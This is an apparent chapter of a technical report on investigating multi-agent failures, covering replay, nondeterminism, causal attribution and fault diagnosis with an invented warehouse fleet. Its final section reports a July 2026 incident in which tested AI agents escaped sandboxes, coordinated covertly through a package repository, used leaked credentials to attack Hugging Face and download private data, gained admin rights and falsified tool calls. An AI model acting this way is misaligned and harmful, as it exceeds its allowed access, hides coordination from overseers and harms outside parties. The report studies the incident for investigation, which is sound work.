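If the fleet keeps learning in deployment, a manifest written at 13:00 is soon out of date. If each robot learned separately and updated its policy every ten minutes, each would have had eight updates by the collision at 14:27, and the fleet would have produced 320 new policies. An investigator who replayed the incident with robot 7's 13:00 policy would find clear differences from the record at almost every step and might suspect tampering.

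Each policy update needs its own identifier, the identifier of the policy it replaced, a hash of the new weights, and the first step at which the robot used it. The first step matters because a robot may receive an update at 14:20:00 and load it several seconds later. The robot may also keep its recurrent state when it changes policies. That state then depends on both policies, so recomputing it from the last reset with only the newer weights gives the wrong result. The investigator has to switch policies at the same step as the robot did.

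The operator should save the weights after each update, because repeating the training may not reproduce them. A policy with a million parameters of four bytes each takes up 4 MB. With 144 updates a day for each of 40 robots, the saved weights take up 23 GB a day, roughly as much as the fleet's compressed step records. A language model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 GB per version, so its operator may have to update it less often or save only the weights that changed.

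### Why identical seeds can give different runs

A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, but two runs can still differ if the programs use the numbers in a different order. Suppose that the robots in a simulation share one generator, and that robots 7 and 12 both choose "forward" when their number is below 0.62 and "wait" when it is between 0.62 and 0.94. The next two numbers are 0.35 and 0.81. If robot 7's process draws first, robot 7 drives and robot 12 waits. If robot 12's process is a millisecond faster in the second run, the actions are swapped. Giving each robot its own generator prevents this.

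Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly used a separate random number generator for each source of randomness when training agents to play the Atari game Breakout. With every source under control, five training runs on the same machine gave identical results. They then let the graphics processor (GPU) use its default arithmetic, which can vary from run to run, and changed nothing else. The final scores had a standard deviation of 12.41% of their mean.

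The differences were tiny at first and changed the agents' choices only after tens of thousands of steps. After that, the agents learned from different experiences and diverged further. Nagarajan and colleagues also ran their deterministic code on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions, and the results differed. Five runs of one game are too few to predict the size of the effect elsewhere, but an investigator can't assume that repeating the training will recreate a lost policy.

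The differences come from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the size of the job.

Since 2025, several studies have measured the effect in language models. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always picked the most likely token, with no random sampling. In a common 16-bit format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across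 the setups, but only about one point on another set of mathematics problems. In one example, the most likely next word was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"), so the two answers continued from different words.

With a 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared, which helps if the operator was already using that format before the incident. If an investigator switches to it afterwards, the reruns will agree with one another but may all differ from what the 16-bit model did during the incident.

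Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads that finish in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes this explanation but rejects it as the main cause. It reports that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same GPU, gave exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changes mainly to the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes the two causes, and notes that operations whose result depends on thread timing are uncommon when modern language models generate text.

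The difference matters to an investigator because nobody can log the exact timing of thousands of threads, but a server can log its batch sizes. If a central server computed all 40 robots' decisions in one batch, a reboot of robot 12 would reduce the batch to 39 and might change the rounding for the others.

Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large model 1,000 times, with the most likely token chosen each time, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests.

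Users of a hosted model usually can't choose such software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from OpenAI's service still diverged at a small number of positions over thousands of requests with fixed seeds.

Even rare differences can prevent an exact rerun of the fleet. Suppose rounding lowers the probability of "forward" from 0.620 to 0.619 and raises that of "wait" by the same amount. The same random number then leads to a different action only if it falls between 0.619 and 0.620, which happens in one decision in 1,000. The fleet makes 40 × 10 × 60 = 24,000 decisions a minute, so an investigator who recomputes one minute of decisions from the logged observations should expect 24 differences. If the differences are independent, the chance of having none in that minute is 0.999²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 27 billion.

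A free rerun would first differ from the log after 2.5 seconds on average. One robot would then be in a slightly different place, and other robots would start to receive observations that are not in the log. A rerun of only the one second between robot 7's choice and the collision would have a 67% chance of matching all 400 decisions. A rerun that begins before robot 31's stall, 92 seconds before the collision, would almost never match.

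### Forcing the logged actions

An investigator can avoid this problem by giving the simulator the logged actions instead of the ones the policies choose in the rerun. Rounding in the policies then has no effect on the robots' paths. If the simulator is deterministic and its saved state is complete, the simulated collision happens again at step 52,318.

The policies can still run alongside the replay, so the investigator can count how often they would have chosen the logged action. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes this approach with language-model agents and reports the share of matching actions instead of claiming an exact replay. In his tests, replay was exact when the model ran on a local machine with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

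*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a similar method for groups of language-model agents. The software restarts the group and intercepts each call the agents make. It returns the logged result if the call's position and content match the log, and stops the replay otherwise. At the step the investigator wants to examine, the agents resume live calls. The replay is guaranteed to be faithful only up to that step, and only if the rest of the software is deterministic and outside data, such as files, is back in its original condition.

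Forced actions stop being reliable once the investigator changes one of them. Suppose robot 15 was following robot 7 at the same speed, one metre behind. The investigator changes robot 7's action at step 52,308 to "wait" and leaves all the other logged actions in place. Robot 7 stops, robot 15 keeps driving forward as it did that afternoon, and the two collide after about 0.7 seconds. The real robot 15 would probably have braked, but the simulation forces it to repeat an action that no longer fits the situation, so the simulated crash isn't evidence of what would have happened.

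After the change, the live policies have to take over from the logged actions. A reasonable rule is to keep forcing a robot's logged actions while its simulated observations match the log, and to switch it to its live policy at the first difference. Robots at the far end of the warehouse could follow the log for longer than robot 15. Because the live policies choose actions partly by chance, a single run shows only one possible outcome. Shah therefore runs each altered case many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, which is the basis of counterfactual tests.

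### What cannot be replayed

An investigator can play back some parts of an incident but cannot rerun them with different robot behavior. For example, the record may show that a worker stepped into the aisle two seconds before the collision. The worker might have stayed where they were if robot 7 had waited, but rerunning the stored policies would not establish this. The investigator can try several plausible reactions in the simulator, but has to present them as assumptions.

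Live services cause a similar problem for language-model agents. A log contains answers only to the requests the agents made. If a changed agent asks a shop for the price of a different product, the log has no answer, and the shop would give today's price. Sending a live request may also have real consequences, such as a second purchase. Shah used imitation tools with repeatable results and excluded real tools with side effects. An operator can prepare by keeping a test copy of each important service, with its data from the time of the incident.

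Physical wear can't be reversed, and the collision may have damaged robot 12's brake further before anyone examines it. An investigator can simulate a roll of one, two or three centimetres per step and see which fits the logged movement, but several combinations of brake wear, load and floor surface may fit equally well.

Once a model is retired, investigators can play back the record of an incident but can't rerun the model. The fleet's operator can prevent this by archiving the weights of its own models, but the user of a hosted model depends on the provider. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a model that is now deactivated. Running the same transcript through a newer model would show how the newer model responds, which may help prevent another incident but is weak evidence of why the old model acted as it did.

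## Finding which agent's decision caused the failure

An investigator who can re-run an incident in a simulator can change one agent's decision and check whether the harm still happens. In a simplified version of the invented collision, with different numbers from the full record, robots 7 and 12 approach the junction at the same moment, and neither can see the other. They collide only if both choose "forward", so changing either robot's decision prevents the collision. Both chose "forward" and collided. The logged probability of that choice was 0.95 under robot 7's policy and 0.02 under robot 12's.

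The collision would not have happened if either robot 7 or robot 12 had waited. Under the but-for test, a decision is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so both robots' decisions count as causes and the test provides no basis for singling out either one.

The probabilities show whose choice was unusual. If the investigator resamples robot 7's action and keeps robot 12's "forward", the robots collide in 95% of reruns. If the investigator resamples robot 12's action and keeps robot 7's, they collide in 2%. Shah bases his method for language-model agents on this kind of resampling.

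Sometimes the usual decision is the one to fix. Robot 7 enters the junction almost every time, so it will hit nearly any robot that strays there. Each time the two robots meet at the junction, the chance of a collision is 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%. Retraining robot 7 to enter only 2% of the time would lower this to 0.04%. A rule that stops robot 12 from sampling any action with a probability below 5% would lower it to zero, but robot 7 would remain just as dangerous to a person who steps into the junction.

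### Failures with more causes than necessary

Now suppose that robot 23 also enters the junction from a third aisle, and that any two robots in the junction will collide. If robot 7 had waited, robots 12 and 23 would still have collided. A collision would also have occurred if only robot 12 or only robot 23 had waited, so the but-for test identifies no robot as the cause. Such a failure is overdetermined, and HANSARD's measure of joint harm detects the same pattern.

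The usual remedy is to test sets of decisions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies this to a model that is close to the stochastic game described at the start and in which each agent acts on its own incomplete observations. A set of decisions is a but-for cause if changing all of them could have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them could not. With three robots in the junction, the decisions of any two form such a set.

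Investigators can then calculate each agent's degree of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a definition by Chockler and Halpern, in which an agent that made m of the k decisions in a set scores m/k for that set, and its degree of responsibility is its highest score across all the sets. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead take a weighted average across the sets, because an agent that appears in many of them had more power over the outcome. The table uses this average with equal weights.

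| Invented case | Smallest sets that prevent the collision | Chockler and Halpern | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots 7 and 12 enter | {7}, {12} | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Robots 7, 12 and 23 enter, and any two collide | {7, 12}, {7, 23}, {12, 23} | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| All three enter, but 12 and 23 can't reach each other | {7}, {12, 23} | Robot 7: 1; others: 1/2 | Robot 7: 1/2; others: 1/4 |

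Testing every set of decisions quickly becomes impossible. In ten seconds the fleet makes 4,000 decisions, which form about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion groups of three. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for causes without trying every combination. In the warehouse, an investigator could also leave out robots that were too far away to affect the junction in time.

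### When other agents would have reacted

The robots in these examples decide at the same time. When agents decide in turn, changing an early decision can change later ones, and the standard definitions can then give odd results.

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a glass of water and poisons it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first decision would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the glass at the second chance. The smallest set that prevents the death therefore contains both the poisoning and the later decision to leave the glass alone, although it is strange to call that harmless second decision a cause.

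A well-known definition by Halpern and Pearl avoids this by letting the investigator hold other decisions at their actual values, which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself. But this approach gives the wrong answer in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The antidote works only in the same liquid as the poison. If the investigator holds the assassin's choice of wine fixed and moves the antidote to the wine, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's decision counts as a cause of the death. In fact, the assassin would have switched to the water. Holding the assassin's choice fixed is the same error as forcing robot 15 to keep driving after robot 7 has stopped.

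Triantafyllou and colleagues' proposed definition starts with a smallest set of decisions whose change would have prevented the outcome. It then compares what each agent knew when it made each decision with what it would have known in the changed version. A decision is part of the cause if the two are the same and only a circumstance if they differ. The assassin's second decision is a circumstance, because the glass would have been clean in the changed version. The bodyguard's decision is neither, because changing the assassin's decision is enough by itself. For a robot, "what it knew" means its observation and recurrent state. The step record contains both for the actual incident, and the simulator can supply them for the changed version.

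Chockler and Halpern's rule gives less responsibility to an agent that would have repeated its mistake. An assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes, while one who would have given up gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues' method doesn't count an agent's own fallback decisions, so both assassins get 1, and an agent can't lower its responsibility by being ready to repeat the mistake.

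Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a 12-decision version of Goofspiel, a card game often used in multi-agent research. Most games had at least 13 separate causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. In most games, at least two of the 12 decisions counted as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information in the changed version. When the researchers corrected this and the bodyguard problem, the total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters a great deal, but it can't show which definition is right, because the researchers scored the definitions against properties they chose themselves. An investigator should therefore state the definition along with the result.

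### The random draws behind a counterfactual

These definitions assume that the investigator knows how chance events would have turned out after the change, but often nobody can know this. Suppose that robot 12's wheels slip in 20% of stops, whether it brakes hard or gently, and that this time it braked hard and slipped. If the cause was a patch of oil that affects both kinds of braking, it would certainly have slipped under gentle braking too. If each kind of braking slips for its own unrelated reasons, the chance that it would have slipped is 20%. The slip rates are the same under both explanations, so the investigator could not tell them apart even with a thousand test stops of each kind.

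Researchers express such explanations as a structural causal model, which treats every random event as fully determined by its known causes and a hidden number called noise. To answer a counterfactual question about what would have happened under a different decision, the investigator works out which noise values fit the record, changes the decision, and recalculates the outcome with the same noise. The transition function T gives only probabilities, and many structural models can match those probabilities but give different counterfactual answers.

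Logging the random number behind each action partly solves the problem. In the full record, robot 7's policy gave "forward" a probability of 0.62 and "wait" 0.32, and the software chose "forward" for any number below 0.62. Suppose the number was 0.60, so the software chose "forward". The investigator then changes an earlier decision by another robot, and robot 7's probabilities become 0.55 for "forward" and 0.39 for "wait". With the same 0.60, the software now chooses "wait".

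But if the software had listed "wait" first, 0.60 would have meant "forward" both before and after the change. The answer depends on the order in which the software lists the actions, so the log must include that order as well as the number. An investigator may reasonably distrust a conclusion that depends on such a detail, and redraw robot 7's later actions many times to see how often the collision happens.

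| Source of chance | What a log can settle | What the investigator must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| A policy's choice of action | The random number and the drawing rule | That the simulator gives the robot a realistic new observation |
| Random events in a simulator | The generator's state | That the changed run uses the same numbers for the same events |
| Sensor noise in the warehouse | The actual reading | How the noise would have affected a different scene |
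| Wheel slip | The actual movement | Whether the same slip would have followed another action |
| A worker's reaction | What the worker did | What the worker would have done |

The assumptions in the last column can change the result. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) assumes noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes can be ordered so that a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. Braking distances have a natural order, from shortest to longest, but "forward", "left" and "wait" have no obvious one.

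In a simulation of six agents moving through a network, where the correct answers were known, the results were still fairly good when the estimated policies were off by up to 0.05 in one probability. Assuming the wrong order could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the correct order did relatively little harm. An investigator who has logged the policies' actual probabilities avoids errors from estimating them, but no log records the correct order.

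### Effects that pass through other agents

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead an investigator about an agent's part in a failure. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues use a simulated hospital in which an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. Suppose the patient dies, and the investigator finds that a different recommendation would have saved them. The other treatment may have been better, or it may have been no better and helped only because the clinician would have overridden it with one that worked.

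To separate these possibilities, the method compares three versions of events:

- in one, the AI makes the alternative recommendation, and the simulation notes how the clinician would have responded from then on;
- another is what actually happened;
- in the last, the AI's actions are the actual ones, but the clinician acts as in the version with the alternative recommendation.

The difference in outcome between the last version and the actual events is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, and it was often most of the effect. In a setting where the clinician was fairly trusting and overrode the AI less often, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at AI recommendations whose replacement would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. For close to 40% of these recommendations, the part that passed through the clinician was above 75 points.

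Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend this to the complete effect of a decision:

total effect = effect through the agents' later actions − reverse effect through the states

The last term measures how the outcome would change if the agents reacted to the changed decision but the environment did not. It is negative when the environment's response helped, so subtracting it increases the total. In the paper's example, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given a failed treatment an 82% chance of success. Of that, 37.4 percentage points came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 from the direct change in the patient's condition.

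Dividing the agents' part of the effect among them is harder, because their separate effects rarely add up to their joint effect. In the sepsis tests, the gap was as large as 95%. The 2024 method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the effect is 0.1 through robot 12 alone, 0.2 through robot 23 alone, and 0.4 through both. Robot 12 adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.15. Robot 23's share is 0.25 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 0.4.

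The rule can give an agent a surprising score of zero. In another test, a language model gave instructions to two robots in a simulated grid. When the researchers changed what one robot picked up, the language model changed its instructions, but it scored zero because it could not act on the environment directly. A traffic coordinator that only sends routes to the warehouse robots might score zero for the same reason, even if its routes sent them into the junction.

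The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of robots. Forty robots form about 1.1 trillion subsets, so an investigator would have to sample them or limit the analysis to a few robots. Triantafyllou and colleagues used two or three agents and a few dozen steps. They acknowledge that the causal assumptions behind such methods often fail in practice, and suggest calculating upper and lower limits instead of a single number.

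### Tracing a failure back through the policies

An investigator needs a way to choose which of thousands of decisions to test. Shefin and colleagues developed a method to identify "Patient-0", the first agent to enter a fragile state. It uses the gradients and curvature of the trained networks and doesn't require rerunning the incident.

The first stage looks at each policy separately. Let a* be the action that the policy prefers for its current observation o. The method assigns this a cost:

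J(o) = −log π(a* | o)

The cost is near zero if the policy is almost certain and rises as the probability of a* falls. The method then changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new cost with the one that a straight line would predict:

L(η) = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

Here ∇J(o) is the slope of the cost at the original observation, and the difference L is the Taylor remainder. L is large where the cost curves sharply, so a small change in the observation there could quickly change the policy's preference. The table shows an invented policy that chooses between "forward" and "wait" and receives the same change in observation in two places.

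| Place | Probability of "forward" before and after | Cost before | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 99.3%, then 98.2% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Near the junction | 62%, then 38% | 0.474 | 0.852 | 0.974 | 0.122 |

Runs without faults provide the normal range for each agent. The first agent whose remainder goes well outside its range becomes the initial suspect.

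This suspect may only be the most sensitive agent, so the second stage uses the critic to look for an earlier source. For every pair of agents, it calculates how much a small change in agent j's action would change agent i's estimated reward, and whether that influence is growing. The influence is growing if equal increases in robot 31's speed lower robot 12's estimated reward by 1, 2 and then 4 points, and shrinking if they lower it by 4, 2 and then 1.

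Here g is the slope of agent i's cost with respect to agent j's action, and H is the curvature of that cost with respect to the same action. Agent j's influence on agent i accelerates when D = gᵀHg is positive. Starting from the suspect, the method scores every other agent by adding up how far that agent's own remainder was from normal in the preceding steps. It counts only steps where the agent's influence on the suspect was accelerating, and it gives recent steps more weight. The highest-scoring agent becomes the new suspect. The search stops when no other agent has a noticeable score or when it would return to an agent it has already visited.

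The results go into a contagion graph, which has a node for each affected agent and arrows for likely influences between them. Each arrow shows how strong the influence was, how often it was both strong and accelerating, and how much time passed between the two agents' first signs of trouble. Each node shows how long the agent's policy stayed unstable. In one example with five agents, the researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 crossed its threshold first, at step 7. The second stage correctly traced the problem to agent 3.

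Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 500 episodes of Simple Spread, in which agents must spread out over a set of landmarks, and 100 episodes of a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. The agents had learned with either the MADDPG or HATRPO algorithm. The table shows how often each stage found the right agent. The middle column covers only cases where the first stage had flagged an agent further down the chain.

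| Task | Algorithm | First stage | Such errors corrected | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

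The paper's text gives 76.9% for the upper StarCraft correction rate, which doesn't match its table. Overall accuracy is 88.2% to 99.4%, far above the 20% to 33% expected from guessing. Most of this accuracy comes from the simple first stage, and the second adds at most 4.7 percentage points. Shefin and colleagues found no other method that addresses the same question, so they made no comparison.

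The evidence for the influence scores is weaker. In a separate test, the researchers applied the same disturbance to an agent twice, once when its calculated influence on another agent was high and accelerating, and once when it was low. If the scores were right, the disturbance at high influence should have caused longer instability. It did in 71% to 82% of pairs in Simple Spread, but in only 54.5% and 59.7% in StarCraft II, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The arrows in a contagion graph are therefore better suited to suggesting which decisions to test than to proving a cause.

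The method also needs data that a deployed fleet may not have:

- every agent's observations and the policy weights, to calculate the slopes;
- records of normal operation, for the usual ranges;
- the states and joint actions;
- a critic that takes everyone's actions as input, or enough records with rewards to train one afterwards.

The invented fleet runs without a critic, so its operator would have to archive the one from training.

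Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure starts with a single agent, and they caused every failure by forcing one agent to take very bad actions. A real collision may begin with two ordinary decisions, as in the simplified junction example, in which case there is no Patient-0 to find. The method might also miss robot 12's worn brake, because the policy could be stable while the robot keeps rolling. Distance in time is another difficulty, because the examples traced influence over a handful of steps, whereas robot 31 stalled 920 steps (92 seconds) before the collision.

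### Faulty actions and faulty sensors

For a fault like the brake, the investigator has to check whether the robot did what its policy chose. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines this as a diagnosis problem for a single agent. The inputs are the policy, a simulator of normal behaviour and the observations from the failed run. A consistency score between 0 and 1 measures how likely those observations would be if every action had worked. If the score falls below a threshold, the task is to find a set of faulty actions that would explain the observations.

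Suppose a healthy brake lets a robot roll more than 2 centimetres in one "wait" out of 1,000, and these rolls are independent. If robot 12's log has three such rolls in a row, the probability of that happening with a healthy brake is one in a billion. The investigator can conclude that "wait" was faulty without knowing why. With a model of how worn brakes behave, the investigator could also test whether wear explains the distances.

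Intermittent faults are harder to diagnose because any given step may or may not have had one. Random policies also make diagnosis harder, because the observations alone may fit several actions. Logging the chosen action, the command and the measured movement removes that difficulty. With several robots, the investigator also has to rule out that robot 15 bumped into robot 12 while robot 12 was waiting.

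Natan and colleagues define the problem and provide test cases for possible solutions in seven standard environments, from balancing a pole to the video game Pong. It is therefore too early to say how accurate such diagnosis can be.

Two different faults can produce the same log. For example, a robot that reports no movement may have a broken motor or a broken position sensor. In *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify sources of error for agents*, Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2024) have other robots bump into the suspect robot to find out which is broken. If its sensor then reports a change in position, the sensor works, so the motor must be at fault. Otherwise, the sensor is broken.

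The researchers' software chooses the test movement for which the two explanations predict the most different readings. Ordering the robot to drive 5 centimetres is useless, since a broken motor and a broken sensor both lead to a reading of zero. Pushing it 5 centimetres should give a reading of 5 if the motor is broken and zero if the sensor is. Most possible movements don't distinguish between the two faults, which makes good ones hard to find by gradual improvement, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. The program learned without instruction that a collision would show which part was broken.

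Utimula and colleagues tested the program on three simulated agents, one of which could not move in one direction because of a motor fault. They trained the program from scratch 50 times with each of two types of neural network. The simpler type produced a useful test movement in 94% of cases, and the other, which has a memory, did so in 78%. These figures measure how often the program found a useful test movement, not how often it would diagnose real robots correctly. The researchers also considered only two explanations for one faulty agent.

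Extra tests are most useful when the original log lacks an independent measurement. In the warehouse, the ceiling cameras would usually show, without another collision, whether robot 12 had moved. If a physical test is still necessary, the investigator should photograph and measure the brake first, because a push could change the condition that caused the accident.

### Attribution for language-model agents

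Groups of language-model agents leave readable transcripts, and researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent at fault. In a typical benchmark, a program receives the transcript of a failed run and must name the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of answers that name the right step, and agent accuracy is the share that name the right agent, even if the step is wrong. If three agents write ten messages each, guessing at random would give an agent accuracy of 33% and a step accuracy of 3%.

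Current methods are not accurate enough to assign fault by themselves. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes even the strongest models as having limited accuracy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several methods on Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs, and finds that all of them are much less accurate at identifying the step that caused the failure than the agent responsible. Its own method identified the step most accurately, but was less accurate at identifying the agent in some longer transcripts.

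The earlier results of Nian, Cao and colleagues (just over half at best) and Agent-Canary-Mas (95.5% with linked records) are far apart, probably because the tasks and available records differed, so neither predicts how well a program would do on a new incident. Even a single benchmark's headline figure needs careful interpretation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the headline figure for the field's standard benchmark is an average over four different test conditions.

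Test design also affects the scores. *BLADE* (2026) uses 1,228 failed runs, some with natural failures and some with errors that researchers inserted. It removes data that would reveal where the inserted errors are, and withholds the correct answer to each task. An investigator usually lacks both, so scores from tests that provide them would be too high. The benchmarks also assume one decisive error, so a program can score well without recognising an overdetermined failure.

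Most of these programs only read the transcript, so their answers are hypotheses about the cause. Testing a hypothesis requires a rerun, as the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) indicates. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods for doing so. CausalFlow replaces one step with a workable alternative and checks whether the task then succeeds. C3, designed for cooperating agents, keeps everything before a decision fixed, tries other messages from one agent, and compares the results.

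The choice of replacement decision determines what the rerun can show. Using an expert's correct answer shows whether a better decision would have prevented the failure, while drawing again from the same model shows whether the agent was likely to have acted differently. In the simplified junction example, an expert who always waits would prevent the collision in either robot's place, while new draws would prevent it 5% of the time for robot 7 and 98% for robot 12. An investigator who reports only one of these results should say which replacement they used.

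Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, that even detailed logs may lack sufficient evidence. If an agent's log contains 200 messages but omits the file the agent read before its mistake, a program analyzing the log may attribute an error in the file to the agent.

### From cause to blame

A causal finding identifies what would have prevented the harm. Blame also depends on what someone knew, what they could have done and what they had a duty to do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic calculate responsibility from the causes alone. They distinguish it from blame, which they note depends on what an agent believed about the consequences of its actions.

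In the sepsis example, the clinician's decision at step 10 had the whole 82-point effect. But the clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, and not how an unfamiliar AI system would react later. If investigators therefore leave out the share of the effect that passed through the AI, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame. That number depends on a judgement about what a clinician should foresee, which no simulation can supply. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's capabilities matter too. For example, a robot whose only available action was "forward" could hardly be at fault for choosing it.

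In the warehouse, investigators need to find out which people or organisations should have acted differently, and the logged probabilities can't show this without the traffic rules. If the rules gave robot 7 priority at the junction, robot 12 broke them by entering, and whoever allowed its software to draw such unlikely actions bears some responsibility. If the rules required every robot to stop first, robot 7's policy made it break them almost every time it arrived.

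The people who set the reward function may also be responsible, since it favours driving straight in whenever the chance of a collision is below 1%. If another robot is waiting at the junction on one approach in four, and enters on 2% of those occasions, the chance of a collision is 0.5%. In that case, Robot 7 did what its training encouraged, and the investigator should ask the people who set the collision penalty at 10 points whether they had calculated how much risk it would make acceptable.

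## Reading very large records: the July 2026 Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The outside investigators had six days on site and over a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. Nobody had planned for the agents to interact or designed the records for investigating a group of agents.

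### An unplanned group

The agents were language models trained with reinforcement learning. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and intended the agents to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package repository, Artifactory, and on 8 July an agent started posting messages there as folder names. Other agents found the messages, and the agents came to use the repository as a message board.

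*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and over the next three days they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private data.

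Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its evidence contained the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' records, just as message identifiers link two robots' logs.

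### What the records lacked

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They mainly used a copy of the board and a set of transcripts.

The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments, because agents had split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators grouped the fragments, which left about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages and some entries they could not classify. They put the total at over 70,000. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, included the agents' written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

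Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. One reason was that containers were sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent read its own messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped too early, and the investigators traced some messages to agents whose transcripts had ended between half an hour and three and a half hours before. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

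The copy of the board also had gaps. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged files through outside services. By the time OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators found attempts to do so but no successful ones, and thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much. A hash of the board kept on another machine could have shown whether messages had been altered.

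The research model was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The investigators could therefore see that an agent had read a message and then joined the attack, but they could not rerun the agent without the message to see whether it would have joined anyway.

### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover these, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them.

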